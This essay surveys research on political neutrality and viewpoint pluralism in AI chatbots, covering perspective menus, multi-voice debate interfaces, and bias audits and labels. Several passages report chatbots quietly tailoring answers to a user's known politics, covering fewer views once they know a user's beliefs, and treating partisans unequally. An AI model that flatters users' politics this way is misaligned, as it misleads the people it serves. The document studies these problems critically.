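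How well an answer covers people's views depends on whether each view counts equally or in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, the participants held six views. An answer that represented only the largest group, with 61% of people, and a mixed group with 5% would cover a third of the views but about two thirds of the people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers should also check for invented views. A chatbot that listed every conceivable opinion would score well on coverage but still mislead its users. If the public holds five views on rent control and a chatbot presents three of them plus one that nobody defends, it covers three fifths of the real views, but only three quarters of the views it presents are real.

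Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The two conditions can conflict. A false claim about a stolen election could qualify because millions of people believe it, while a well-supported argument that few people have heard qualifies only on the evidence. The result also depends on who applies the definition. A national survey would miss views that are common in other countries, a panel of experts might exclude popular moral positions, and a company could exclude views that embarrass it.

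Requiring agreement across camps, as X's Community Notes do, would prevent either camp from deciding alone what a chatbot says. But most notes never appear, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and a chatbot that waited for such agreement would have little to offer on the most disputed subjects. It would make more sense to choose an answer's factual claims based on evidence and its value positions based on surveys of the public. Somebody would still have to separate the facts from the values, and people disagree about how to do that on subjects such as medical treatment for transgender minors.

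### A menu of political lenses

Andrew Hall proposes letting users choose a perspective from a menu. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he imagines someone asking whether the state should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. A chatbot that knows from earlier conversations that the user supports trans inclusion could quietly make the best case against restrictions. The user might never hear about data suggesting that some treatments harm children, or about the stricter guidelines in several European countries. With a menu, the user would have to select a perspective, such as an "LGBTQ+ Rights lens" or a "conservative social values lens", and would know that the answer came from one side.

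Hall built a simple version in which the user first gets a neutral answer from Google's Gemini and can then request answers from several ideological perspectives. He also considers other designs. A chatbot could show two perspectives side by side, which ensures that users see both, but they have to read more and someone has to choose the pair. Or users could pick a perspective before they ask anything, but they might then forget their choice and be left in an echo chamber.

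The main objection to a menu is that it could make it easier for people to choose views like their own, since most liberals and conservatives chose the like-minded bot in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. Hall's prototype reduces this risk by showing everyone the neutral answer first, but he admits that users might rarely open the other perspectives. He has no data on how people would use the menu, and lists as an open question whether it would leave them better informed than quiet personalisation does.

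A menu of perspectives has an advantage over separate slanted chatbots if all the perspectives use the same facts. A provider could require the chatbot to consult independent fact-checkers for every perspective, as the two slanted fact-checking bots had to, and let the perspectives differ in how they weigh mercy against retribution.

Hall suggests that political groups could help write the perspectives that represent them. A company writing these perspectives alone might produce caricatures, and involving the groups would also meet Mill's demand that people hear arguments from those who believe them. But if anyone could publish a perspective, the company would have to decide which to display first, and so would regain much of the power it had given away. Hall discloses that he receives consulting income from Meta, which would have to make such decisions.

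### Several voices in one conversation

A chatbot could also present disagreement without asking the user to pick a side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes a screen on which a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher answer the same question in parallel. The design is meant to make people think harder by ensuring that no single answer looks finished.

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about Covid-19 were true. Half of them were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing the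 single adviser. The benefit was clear for people with mainstream views, but debate's 4.7-point advantage among the sceptics could have been due to chance.

One honest chatbot could still do better than a debate. When the single adviser argued for the truth, people ended up right about 84% of the time, according to a calculation from the study's results. When it argued for a falsehood, they were right about 37% of the time. At those rates, a single adviser would beat the debate if it argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time. The slanted fact-checking bots would exceed that threshold, since they judged at least 80% of headlines correctly. A debate mainly protects people who cannot tell whether their adviser is reliable.

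Showing several voices can also mislead users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes research by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. If most of the voices on a screen agree, users may feel outnumbered, even though one model may have written them all. Voices that are supposed to differ may agree too much. The same paper cites work by Shi and Haupt in which models simulating 277 professional philosophers produced agreement on subjects where the real philosophers disagree.

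Models also have trouble recognising distinct opinions. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they overestimate the number of viewpoints in a discussion and misread statements that concede a point to the other side. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints when they have information about the user's beliefs, so users who reveal their politics may see less variety. A provider could reduce this by generating the different views before giving the model any information about the user.

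Another remedy is to use separate models. Shangbin Feng and colleagues developed a system in which a general model draws on smaller ones, each trained on text from a different political or cultural community. This might preserve real disagreements better than asking one model to represent every view, but communities with little published text would still be hard to represent. Most research on such systems evaluates them with automatic scores or expert judgements, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would read all the views or only the one they like.

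### Shared tests and independent audits

People need to know how the chatbots behave to choose sensibly among these designs. Brookings knows of no industry-wide test of political bias and calls for one that outsiders can run. Companies' own tests may measure different things, and a company could design a test that its product passes. Independent researchers have found problems that an average score would hide, such as Grok accommodating conservatives but not liberals on abortion.

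The difficulty is agreeing on what to measure. Stray and colleagues' test rewards equal approval, while Poole-Dayan and colleagues' rewards covering many viewpoints. The same answer can do well on one and badly on the other. In the second test, OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on one set of questions but came last on another when the researchers weighted viewpoints by popularity. If governments or large customers adopted a single score, companies would probably train their models to maximise it, and their chatbots would become more alike. As with pooled feedback, somebody would also have to decide whose judgements count.

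Large surveys of users are also expensive to repeat, and Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, using a Google model to predict how well people would feel an answer represented them. The model's ranking of the chatbots closely matched the human ranking. Such a tool could screen new models cheaply between surveys, but it could also share blind spots with the models it judges.

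Fisher and colleagues prefer a "political nutrition label" to a single score. The label would list a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and describe its training text and the people who rated its answers. Because standards of neutrality vary, each country and language would need its own label. In the United States, companies might challenge compulsory rules under the First Amendment, which protects corporate speech. The federal procurement order avoids part of this problem because it covers only models the government buys.

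Labels might also weaken the benefits of variety. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot persuades people less when they suspect it of favouring the other party. An accurate "left-leaning" label could help a conservative choose a chatbot for a second opinion, but could also make them less willing to believe it when it is right.
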